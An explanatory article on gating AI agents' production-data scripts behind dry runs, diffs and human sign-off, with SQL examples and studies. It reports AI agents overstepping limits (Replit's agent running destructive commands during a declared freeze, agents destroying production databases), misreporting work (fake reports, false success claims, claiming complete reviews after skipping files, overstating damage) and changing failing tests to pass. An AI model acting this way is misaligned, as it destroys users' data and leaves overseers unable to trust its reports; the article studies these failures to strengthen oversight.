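# Dry Runs, Diffs and Human Review Before AI Agents Run Scripts That Change Production Data

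## What the practice is and the argument for it

An organisation can require a dry run, a diff and a sign-off before an AI agent runs a script that changes live business data. A dry run shows what the script would do without changing anything. It produces a diff, which lists the changes with the old and new value of each item. A sign-off is a named person's approval of one specific change after seeing the diff. The script runs for real only after the sign-off. All three safeguards come from ordinary software work, where people apply them to their own commands and each other's. Agents now write and run such scripts too, often faster than anyone reads them, and how much the safeguards protect data in that setting is an open question.

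### Agents, harnesses and live data

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. The software developer Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions from Twitter users before settling on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

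A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a second program, the harness, to act on anything. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. A user types a task, and the harness sends it to the model with a description of the available tools, such as a file editor, a shell (a program that executes typed commands) or a database connection. The model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its input. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which either issues another call or finishes. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a single session.

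Only the harness accesses the database, acting on text that the model wrote, so a check can go between the writing and the execution. Many harnesses already put a permission prompt there, which asks the user to allow a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found some form of approval during the run in 15 of them. A permission prompt is much weaker than a sign-off, because it typically shows the person a command, whereas a sign-off applies to a change whose effects somebody has already worked out.

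A database is a set of tables. In a shop's table of orders, each row is one order, and the columns hold details such as the customer, order date, payment date and status. Production data is the copy that the business runs on. The website reads it when a customer looks up an order, and warehouse staff use it to decide what to pack. Developers usually keep separate test copies, which they can damage without affecting the business.

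A mutating run, unlike one that only reads production data, changes stored data or triggers something outside the database, such as an email or a payment. Most business databases use a language called SQL, in which the usual command for changing existing rows is UPDATE. According to the *UPDATE* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the command changes the chosen columns in every row that satisfies its condition. The command looks about the same whether the condition matches one row or a million.

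That is why it helps to distinguish a command from its effects, meaning the lasting changes that a run leaves behind, whether or not the command names them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. A file in the project, called the Makefile, determines what `make clean` deletes. The same command deletes only the build folder in one of the paper's two example projects, but deletes the source code and the project's whole history in the other.

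### An invented example: cancelling unpaid orders

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to cancel all orders that have gone unpaid for more than 30 days. This example is invented, but agents have damaged real booking records. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case at an Australian gym.

The right answer is 312 orders. The agent looks at the orders table, finds a column called `payment_date`, and writes a script around this command:

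```
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE order_date < CURRENT_DATE - 30
  AND payment_date IS NULL
  AND status <> 'cancelled';
```

The script cancels every order that is more than 30 days old, has an empty payment date and is not already cancelled. This is correct for customers who pay by card, because the shop fills in the payment date when the payment arrives. But some business customers pay by invoice, and the shop records their payments in a different table, so the payment date on their orders stays empty even after they pay. The condition therefore matches 4,600 old invoiced orders that have been paid, along with the 312.

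The script cancels 4,912 orders, about 94 percent of them wrongly.

It also queues emails to customers, although nothing in its text refers to email. Some years ago a developer at the shop added a trigger to the orders table. PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior* defines a trigger as an instruction to the database to execute a particular function automatically whenever a certain kind of operation takes place. This one fires once for each order whose status changes to "cancelled" and queues a cancellation email to the customer. There are now 4,912 emails waiting to go out, most of them to businesses that have paid.

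None of this produces an error. PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 4912`, meaning that 4,912 rows were updated, but the agent's script does not check that number. The script prints "Done" and ends with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success. The harness passes both to the model, and the agent reports to the shop that it has cancelled the overdue orders.

### The practice in order

With the practice in place, the same job would have five steps.

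The practice starts with a dry run. clig.dev's *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, a guide for people who build command-line programs, lists `--dry-run` as a standard option that describes the changes a command would make without running it. Under Google's *CLI guidelines*, a user should be able to add the option anywhere and trust that the tool will change nothing anywhere. Neither definition specifies how the tool finds out what would happen. It might work the changes out from the command, or it might carry them out somewhere harmless and discard the result. For the shop, a useful dry run would report at least that the script would cancel 4,912 orders.

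The rehearsal produces a diff. Programmers know the word from tools that compare two versions of a file and print the lines that differ. For a database, the natural unit is the row. For example, an entry might show that order 20418 has the status "delivered" now and would have the status "cancelled" after the script runs. The full diff has 4,912 such entries, or more if it covers the emails.

Then a person approves or rejects the change. In the shop, this might be the manager who handles accounts and knows that some customers pay by invoice. The manager approves only this specific change to these orders. General permission for the agent to "tidy up the orders table" would not count, nor would clicking "always allow".

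The real run comes next, and it should make the change that the manager approved. But hours may pass between the diff and the run. In that time, customer payments can change the data, and an agent can rewrite the script in seconds. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which covers agents at research installations, therefore ties each approval to a specific target, a proposed change and the conditions under which the approval is valid, and calls for a second check of the approval just before execution.

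The last step is to check the data itself after the script runs. A person or program uses a read-only query to find how many orders the script cancelled, which ones, and what is in the email queue, then compares the results with the approved diff. This check cannot prevent a bad change, but it can limit the harm by catching wrong cancellations within an hour instead of a month.

Not every command needs all of these checks. The clig.dev guidelines grade dangerous commands by severity. Deleting one file may need no confirmation, but for a complex bulk modification that is hard to undo, like the shop's job, developers should usually make the program ask for confirmation and consider offering a dry run. Six cyber security agencies from five countries make a similar distinction for agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want human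 approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, and their examples of costly errors include the deletion of critical records. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. That matters in the shop's case because the model had misread how the shop records payments. Under that misreading, the job was routine and the model had no reason to ask anyone.

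The same agencies go further than the practice, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice would probably not have given an agent the job.

Some products already work roughly in this order. Hodnett's *Data and Script Operations* describes Alchemist, a platform made by Chipp, where an agent can propose a "data operation", which changes a customer's live database rather than the customer's code. Data operations have a dry-run mode and an execute mode, and each operation needs explicit approval before anything touches the database. Zhong and colleagues built a version for files, a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a staging area while the original files stay unchanged. The user reviews the net result and then commits or discards it, and the agent cannot commit its own changes.

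Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, includes the rehearsal and the list of effects but replaces human sign-off with an automated review. For each command, it saves a snapshot, runs the command in a sealed-off environment, and compiles a short report of what the command did. A second language model reads the report and decides whether to keep the result or restore the snapshot.

In both YoloFS and Caper, the command runs before anyone judges it, and approval determines only whether the result is kept. A script for a live database, however, will often have to run twice, once as a rehearsal and once for real, and the second run can differ from the first.

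### The argument in five premises

Defenders of the practice argue that an agent should not start a run that makes consequential changes to production data until a person has approved a diff from a dry run. The argument covers accidents, in which an agent makes a mistake while trying to do its task, but not deliberate attacks. It rests on five premises, which the following sections test in turn.

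1. A success message does not show that the script made the right change. In the shop, "Done" and exit code 0 came back after 4,600 wrong cancellations.
2. A rehearsal can show the effects beforehand. The dry run has to turn up the 4,912 orders, and preferably the 4,912 emails as well, while the live data stays as it was.
3. A reviewer who sees the effects will notice a wrong one. The manager has to look at what the rehearsal produced and realise that most of those orders do not belong there.
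4. What runs is what the reviewer approved. The script must still be the same script and the orders must still be in the state that the diff showed. The agent must also have no other way of making the change.
5. Undo and limited permissions do not make the review unnecessary. If the shop could simply restore the orders afterwards, or give the agent a database account too restricted to do much harm, it might not need the manager at all.

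The first premise only gives a reason to want more than the script's own report. Whether a dry run and a sign-off meet that need depends on the second and third premises together, because the practice stops a bad change only if the rehearsal exposes it and the reviewer notices it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that rehearsals exposed 90 percent of bad changes and reviewers noticed 80 percent of those exposed. The practice would then stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of bad changes, and managers would approve the other 28 in every 100. "Will notice", in the third premise, therefore has to mean "will notice often enough", and how often is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The third premise also assumes that there is a reason for the reviewer to be a person. If a second model caught as many bad changes as the manager does, the case for a dry run and a diff would stand, but the case for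 a human sign-off would need other support, such as the wish to have somebody accountable.

If the fourth premise fails, the script does damage even after a perfect review. The manager might reject the 4,912-order diff, then rightly approve a 312-order diff after the agent corrects the script. If the old version then runs by mistake, the customers are no better off than if nobody had reviewed it. The review also doesn't protect customers who pay for their orders after the approval.

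The fifth premise is about the time that review takes. Each run takes up a reviewer's time, and the review delays work that the team gave to an agent to save time. Even if the first four premises are true, the practice could still be a waste if backups and a restricted account gave the same protection and took less time.

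## Why a script can damage data and still report success

The shop's agent reported success after thousands of wrong cancellations. According to the first premise, this happens easily enough that nobody should treat a success message as evidence that the data is right.

### Four signals that people confuse

Someone who says a run "worked" may be relying on the exit code, the database's reply, the agent's written report or the data itself. The first three can all look fine while the data is wrong.

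An exit code of 0 means only that the program reached its end without hitting anything that its author had treated as a failure.

The database's reply is more direct evidence of what changed. `UPDATE 4912` is an accurate row count, and it would have alarmed anyone who knew that the number should be 312, but it means little without an expected number to compare it with. Some commands don't return a count. When TRUNCATE empties a table, PostgreSQL returns `TRUNCATE TABLE` however many rows the table held.

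The model writes the agent's report from the text it has received, which includes the task, its own plan and the output of its tool calls. If the script printed only "Done", the report could mention the 4,600 wrong cancellations only by chance.

That leaves querying the data, but a query can mislead if it repeats the script's mistake. If the agent checks its work by counting the orders that still match the script's condition, it will get zero, which looks like a perfect result even if the condition was wrong. A useful check has to use data that the script did not, such as the table where the shop records invoice payments.

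### How damage goes unnoticed

All the mistakes below are older than AI agents, and experienced developers make them too. The code examples are made up and use the same online shop as before.

The most common-looking one is a condition that selects too much. Suppose the shop wants to take 10 percent off clearance shoes and clearance bags:

```
UPDATE products SET price = price * 0.9
WHERE category = 'shoes' OR category = 'bags' AND clearance;
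```

SQL applies AND before OR, so this command discounts every pair of shoes in the shop, along with the clearance bags. The command breaks none of the database's rules, so PostgreSQL returns a row count and no error.

A correct command can also run in the wrong environment. Suppose the shop's test copy is called staging:

```
cd /srv/shop-staging
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "TRUNCATE carts"
```

The first line moves to the staging folder but does not change the database address in `DATABASE_URL`. If that address is still for production, customers lose their shopping carts, and the reply is the same as on staging. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, saw this in 23 trials on one database system, where small models emptied production with a command meant for staging because every connection started in the production data. Antipov (2026), in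 *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case outside experiments in which Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment, and backups saved only part of the data. The agent reported that damage accurately, and the Russian headline quotes it as saying that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame.

Then there are effects that the command does not name:

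```
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id = 7;
```

If a developer has linked the orders table to the customers table with a rule called ON DELETE CASCADE, deleting customer 7 also deletes all of that customer's orders, and anything that depends on those orders through the same kind of rule. PostgreSQL still returns `DELETE 1`, because it counts only the row deleted from the customers table. Similarly, `UPDATE 4912` did not count the shop's cancellation emails. A similar problem can occur with junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location on the disk. Deleting a folder that contains a junction can also delete whatever is stored at that location. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one such accident.

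Sometimes an error does occur and the script discards it:

```
try: send_refund(order)
except Exception: pass
```

A Python script might attempt each refund and, if anything goes wrong, move on to the next order. Developers write it this way so that one bad order won't stop a batch of thousands. But if the payment provider is down for an hour, the script works through the whole list, refunds nobody and reports success with exit code 0. Zhong and colleagues collected several reports of a related problem, in which agents changed failing tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program.

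A script can also finish only part of its work:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = 20977;
INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount) VALUES (20977, 'n/a');
```

The second command fails because "n/a" is not an amount. The first change stays unless the script puts both commands in a transaction, which makes the database apply both or neither. Without a transaction, the order counts as refunded, but there is no refund. When psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program, runs a file of commands, it prints any error, continues with the rest of the file by default, and still returns exit code 0. Rerunning a failed script can make things worse. If the discount script stops halfway through a list of products and somebody restarts it from the top, the products in the first half end up 19 percent cheaper instead of 10.

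Finally, the success message may describe the plan:

```
cancel_all(orders)
print(f"Cancelled {len(orders)} orders")
```

`len(orders)` is the length of the list the script started with, so the message would be the same if `cancel_all` skipped half of the orders. An agent's final report can be wrong in the same way, because the model's own plan is part of the text it works from. The sentence "I cancelled the overdue orders and verified the result" reads the same whether or not the agent verified anything.

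### The Replit case

Several of these problems occurred together in July 2025, in probably the best-known accident of this kind. Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

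Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything, but the freeze existed only as instructions in the conversation, and Replit had no means of enforcing it. The agent ran some queries that returned no results, then ran destructive commands. According to SaaStr, the development and live versions of the app used the same database, which nobody at SaaStr had realised. The agent could therefore damage live data without connecting to a different database.

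The agent's reports were unreliable even before the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported the results of a test. When Lemkin questioned it after the deletion, the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and, as Fortune reported, called the episode "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also overstated the damage, telling him that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version.

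That was wrong. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which suggests that the model confidently answered a question it had no information about. SaaStr and Lemkin both called it lying. Whether or not it was, an owner who believed the agent might have given up on data that the platform could still restore.

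Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The company responded by separating development databases from production ones, among other changes. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database. This separation makes a repeat of the accident much less likely, even if the agent's reports are no more reliable than before.

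### What agents do after causing damage

Replit's agent admitted the deletion when its user asked, but one incident doesn't show what agents usually do. Zhong and colleagues, who built the YoloFS file system, gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where users file bug reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They worked through 100 reports by hand to define their labels, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

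Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing any damage from it.

The study looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user, and a single report could involve all three. The model contributed to 168 reports. In 76 of them it pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive, and in 50 it took roughly the right action but applied it far too broadly. In another 27 it misused a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell expands an unescaped tilde to the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. In 56 reports the model did not follow an instruction. In half of those, the instruction was no longer in the model's input because the harness had condensed a long session to save space. A freeze that exists only in the conversation,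 like Lemkin's, can disappear this way without anybody lifting it.

The harness was a contributing factor in even more reports (218). Often it had a rule against an action, but the agent could do the same thing another way, such as with a shell command instead of the built-in file tool. The user was a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the permission prompt gave too little information to help.

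Zhong and colleagues also recorded the agent's reaction where the report made it clear. In 68 percent of those cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21 percent, it recognised the harm and apologised. In the other 11 percent, it misreported what had happened, for instance by making up test results or recovery steps. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

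These percentages come from public reports, which are not a random sample, so they don't estimate how agents behave in general. People report damage that they noticed and that annoyed them enough to write about it. When an agent spots and repairs its own mistake, nobody has a reason to file a bug report, which probably pushes the 68 percent up. Damage that nobody has discovered is missing, which pushes it down. The figures also mix accidents with demonstrated attacks, where one would expect the agent to carry on regardless. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the cases where their awareness is known, which is about what one would expect from a collection of user complaints. The reports do establish that agents can cause serious damage and continue without mentioning it, and that this is not a freak event.

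*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 ordinary working sessions between developers and coding agents, and found 16,118 episodes where the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58 percent of them, the agent had reported its work inaccurately, typically by claiming that something worked when it did not. But in 90.5 percent of the episodes the developer lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

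This is limited reassurance, because the study counts only episodes in which a developer pushed back, so it misses any false report that fooled its reader. The developers were also mostly working on code with the agent in front of them and could object within minutes, whereas a script that runs against a production database overnight has nobody watching it. Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. The growth was not statistically significant within editor or command-line sessions taken separately, so it may partly reflect a change in how people use agents.

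### How often a claim of success is false

In a benchmark, a program checks the outcome of every run, so the results don't depend on who chooses to complain. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used two benchmarks to study "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise.

The larger set consists of 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, where models act as customer service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Another model plays the customer, and a program compares the final state with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's closing message, and a manual check of 200 matched the sorting in 91.5 percent of cases. False success made up 45 percent of the failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the retail tasks. In most of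 the other failures, the agent admitted it could not do the job or its message was ambiguous.

These figures are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12 percent of such claims in the airline and retail tasks were false. The agent's claim of success is therefore useful evidence, and it may be enough for a low-stakes task, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a few thousand cancellations went to the right customers.

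In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated email, payment, music and other apps. They finish by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani did not have to interpret any wording. Of 1,879 failed runs, 75.8 percent had recorded "success". That figure excludes agent designs that recorded "success" every time, as well as runs that stopped without recording anything, so it does not describe the whole benchmark.

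Advani's study shows that an agent's claim to have finished a task may not match what is in the database. It does not measure how often agents damage data, because its examples mostly concern work that never happened, such as a refund that the agent announced but never made.

In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently instead of relying on the agent's word, false success fell to 3 percent of failures. An independent check may well help, but the 3 percent comes from 15 cases in a single set of tasks, which also differ from the airline and retail tasks in other ways. Advani treats the check as a hypothesis for why the rate was lower.

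Another option is to have a second model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five models as judges with five prompts, including one with a checklist and one that left out the agent's closing message. He scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even when given the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks left out of its training data.

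The judges could not query the database. They did badly because they relied on surface signs that would also fool a person in a hurry. Confident wording made them rate a run as more complete, whether or not it was. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, long sequences of actions swayed them even when the agent had only read data.

All of these models are now out of date. The tau2-bench agents included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the AppWorld agents, which included GPT-4o, were older still. The judges included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so no single rate can be applied to newer models.

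### Newer models

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models, most of them in their developer's own command-line product. The tasks were long but feasible: turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, or review a set of code files for security, infrastructure or release problems. Each agent had to review every file and report how it had done the review. The researchers did not break any tools or hide any files, and they checked that the material fitted within each model's limits.

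They then compared the final report with a record of what the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even so, agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. The agent disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of these incomplete reviews. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of them and didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent.

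| Model | Runs that missed at least one file | Share of those claiming a complete review | Share of those not mentioning the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% |
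| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% |

The Gemini row covers only two of the five tasks, because the model refused the code reviews.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. Delegating parts of the work to other agents improved coverage, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent was no more honest about it.

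Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes the problem. If the grading process used in training doesn't verify that a model did the work, it rewards a convincing summary either way. They did not test this explanation. They note that OpenAI had tried to fix the problem in an earlier model by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6 percent were still misleading.

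These rates may not be typical. The researchers made the tasks demanding because easier ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and newer versions of several of these models have since appeared. The agents were also reading files, whereas the shop's agent was changing data. Results were better but still not good in the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, where agents did change data. Small models left no usable account of the damage in 149 of 739 damaging trials, mostly because they ran out of turns before writing one.

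The study of file reviews is most relevant to the last step, the check after the run. If the shop asks an agent to confirm that all 4,912 cancelled orders were unpaid, the agent might look at a few hundred and report that it checked them all. A query that lists every cancelled order with a matching invoice payment would return 4,600 rows, so the manager could see how many paid orders were cancelled without relying on anyone's summary.

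## Dry runs: how they are made and what they miss

The second premise is that a dry run can show a script's effects in advance. Developers build dry runs in at least five ways, and which effects show up depends heavily on the method.

### What counts as a dry run

A dry run uses the script and data intended for the real run to work out what would change, without altering the data or affecting anything outside it. People often mistake several weaker checks for dry runs.

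A test runs the code on made-up data. If the agent tests its cancellation script on ten invented orders, all from customers who pay by card, the script passes. That result is valid for card orders, but the script causes trouble with the shop's 4,600 real invoiced orders, which whoever wrote the test didn't know about.

A syntax check only establishes that the database can parse the command. The shop's command is perfectly good SQL.

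A read-only query comes closer to showing what the script would do. The agent can put the script's condition into a `SELECT count(*)` and find that 4,912 rows match, without changing anything. This takes seconds and is worth doing before any bulk change. It won't show the emails, though, because the trigger fires only when an order's status changes.

An agent can also just write down what it expects a script to do, such as "cancel the overdue orders and nothing else." *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such predictions are, using 400 calls to small simulated business systems, such as one that stores a fund's holdings. For each call, a model received all the data as it stood before the call and the source code the call would run, and had to predict the reply and every change to the data. A program then compared the prediction with what the code actually did.

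The seven models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a call changed nothing, they predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99 percent of the time. When a call changed something, they got the data exactly right in only 19 to 25 percent of cases, even with reasoning switched on. On a larger set of calls, accuracy was 53 to 81 percent when a call made one change and 1 to 6 percent when it made five.

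One wrong field made the whole prediction count as wrong, and some fields, such as the time of the call, are impossible to predict. But such fields appeared in only about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. More often, models left out records that the code added along the way, such as a log entry. The shop's queued emails are this kind of effect. Wrong predictions also looked convincing. In a run without reasoning, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they got three or more changes wrong.

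Newer models probably predict better. But the models in this experiment had all the data and code, which an agent working on a large production system rarely has. There is little reason to rely on a prediction when it is possible to run the code safely and check the result.

### A flag that skips the writes

The cheapest real dry run is an option inside the script:

```
for order in overdue:
    if args.dry_run:
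        print(f"Would cancel order {order.id}")
    else:
        cancel(order)
```

The script reads the production data and runs its usual logic, but prints a line instead of making each write. This works with any database and almost any language. For the shop, it would print 4,912 lines, which should be reason enough to stop the run.

The printed line only describes what the script's author thinks `cancel(order)` does. The dry run never calls `cancel`, so the trigger never fires and the output doesn't show any emails. The author also has to put the check in front of every write, because the dry run will carry out any write that lacks one.

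A dry run can also miss the effects of steps that depend on earlier writes. Suppose the script cancels the orders, then looks up all orders cancelled today and returns their goods to stock. In the dry run, the cancellations never happen, so the second step finds nothing and reports that no stock would change. The real run would put the goods from 4,912 orders back on sale, including goods that customers received months ago.

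PyPI's `consequence` page describes a Python tool meant to solve this without relying on the script's author. The tool replaces the Python functions that write files, start other programs or open network connections. The script really runs, but its writes go to a temporary layer, and when it reads a file back, it gets what it wrote. If the script uses SQLite, a small database stored in a single file, the tool gives it a copy in memory. The tool's report lists each effect with the line of code that caused it.

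By default, the tool refuses network calls rather than faking them, because a fake reply could make the script behave differently than a real one would. It misses any code that bypasses the replaced functions. It also has no equivalent in-memory copy for PostgreSQL, so it wouldn't help the shop much. An earlier version continued when it couldn't replace a function, and once reported a clean plan for a program that dropped a table. The current version stops with an error.

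When an agent writes the script, the same model usually writes the dry-run mode too. If the model had no information about a trigger that sends emails, the dry run won't include a warning about them. The model may also fix a bug in the real branch without updating the dry-run branch, so the dry run no longer matches what the script does.

A dry-run flag may have no effect. On the Alchemist platform that Hodnett documents, a user can approve a script as "dry run only", and the platform then leaves out the `--execute` option. This prevents changes only if the script was written to check for that option. Otherwise, the "dry run" would change the live database. For plain SQL, Alchemist executes the statements itself, rolls them back, and shows the real row counts, so it doesn't depend on the agent to include a check.

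A simple precaution is to rehearse scripts with a read-only database account. If a script is missing a check, its attempt to write then causes a permission error instead of 4,912 cancellations.

### Comparing a description with a record

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, works differently. Developers use it to set up servers, networks and databases at a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). They write a configuration that describes what should exist, and Terraform makes the changes needed to match it. It also keeps a state file, which records the real objects it manages.

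HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how Terraform plans changes. Terraform looks up the objects in its records to bring the state up to date, compares them with the configuration, and lists what it would create, alter or destroy to make the two match. The command does not make any of these changes.

A separate command, `terraform apply`, carries out the changes. It normally makes a new plan, shows it and prompts for approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. `-auto-approve` skips the prompt, even for deletions. A user can also save a plan to a file and pass that file to `apply`. Terraform then treats the file as the approval and runs without a prompt. According to HashiCorp's tutorial, it performs only the changes listed in the plan.

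This works well because Terraform makes all the changes itself and can work out in advance what each one involves. An arbitrary script can call any function, so no planner can produce a similar list for it. The shop could use Terraform to set up its database server, but not to cancel orders.

The plan also depends on Terraform's state file. Terraform looks up only the objects listed in that file, so it treats anything else in the cloud account as if it didn't exist. The option `-refresh=false` saves time by skipping the lookup, but HashiCorp warns that the plan can then be incomplete or wrong. The plan counts infrastructure, not the data it holds, so "one database to destroy" looks the same whether the database is empty or holds years of work.

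### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026, an empty Terraform state file and then a full one led an AI agent to delete a production database. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, knows Terraform well enough to teach it. He founded DataTalks.Club, a community with free courses on data engineering and machine learning, whose course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

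In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes moving a second website to AWS with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude advised him to keep the new site's Terraform setup separate, but he added it to the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When Claude ran `terraform plan`, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and proposed to build all of it from scratch. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls that the plan had about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. The number was a very good warning, but he had turned off Claude's permission prompts, and the agent began applying the plan while he was still taking the number in. He stopped it partway, after it had created some duplicates.

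Grigorev then told Claude to delete only the new resources, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to the archive. Claude unpacked it, and Grigorev didn't notice that this replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system.

Some of the duplicates were awkward to delete one by one, so Claude proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes every resource listed in the state file. It argued that since Terraform had created the resources, Terraform should remove them. This would have been reasonable with the state file Grigorev thought was in place, so he let it go ahead. The command destroyed the production database, the private network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application.

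AWS had deleted the database's automatic nightly snapshots along with it. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10 percent to his bill, and support staff found a snapshot that his console didn't show. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

The dry run was only part of the problem. The first plan was wrong about what existed, but its length made the error obvious at once. Before the deletion, a plan in Terraform's destroy mode would have listed the production database, because the production state file was in place by then. Grigorev's timeline describes the command that caused the deletion as an auto-approve command, so Terraform skipped its usual request for approval. He blames himself for delegating the plan, apply and destroy commands, which he says "removed the last safety layer". He now reads each plan and runs the Terraform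 commands himself.

### Validation on the server

A server can also process a request as usual but stop just before saving the result. In Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, a request to change something normally passes through a series of checks, some of which can alter it, before the server stores it. According to Kubernetes' documentation, a request with `dryRun=All` goes through every stage except storage, and the server returns the object it would have saved.

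A server-side dry run catches mistakes that the sender can't see, because the server fills in missing values, applies the organisation's rules and rejects a request that breaks them. A weaker version runs on the sender's own computer. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* (2018) describes this version as only printing the object that the program would send, so no server checks it.

Some organisations add their own checks that also have side effects, such as updating a usage quota in another system. Kubernetes can't detect whether such a check is safe to run in a dry run, so the server rejects the dry run unless the check's developer has declared it safe. This is sensible because a user who gets an error at least knows that the dry run didn't happen.

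A Kubernetes request that includes `?dryRun` without the value `All` makes a real change. Random identifiers and timestamps in a dry run's result will differ from those in the real run. A dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so an organisation can't use Kubernetes permissions to let an agent do dry runs but not make real changes. Something between the agent and the server has to enforce that restriction.

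A dry run also misses what happens after Kubernetes stores a request. Normally, other programs detect the new object and start applications, reserve addresses or fetch files. A dry run stores nothing, so these programs have nothing to act on. According to the documentation for Knative, a project for running web services on Kubernetes, a dry run starts no containers and contacts no outside systems. A request for an application that crashes on startup could therefore pass every check.

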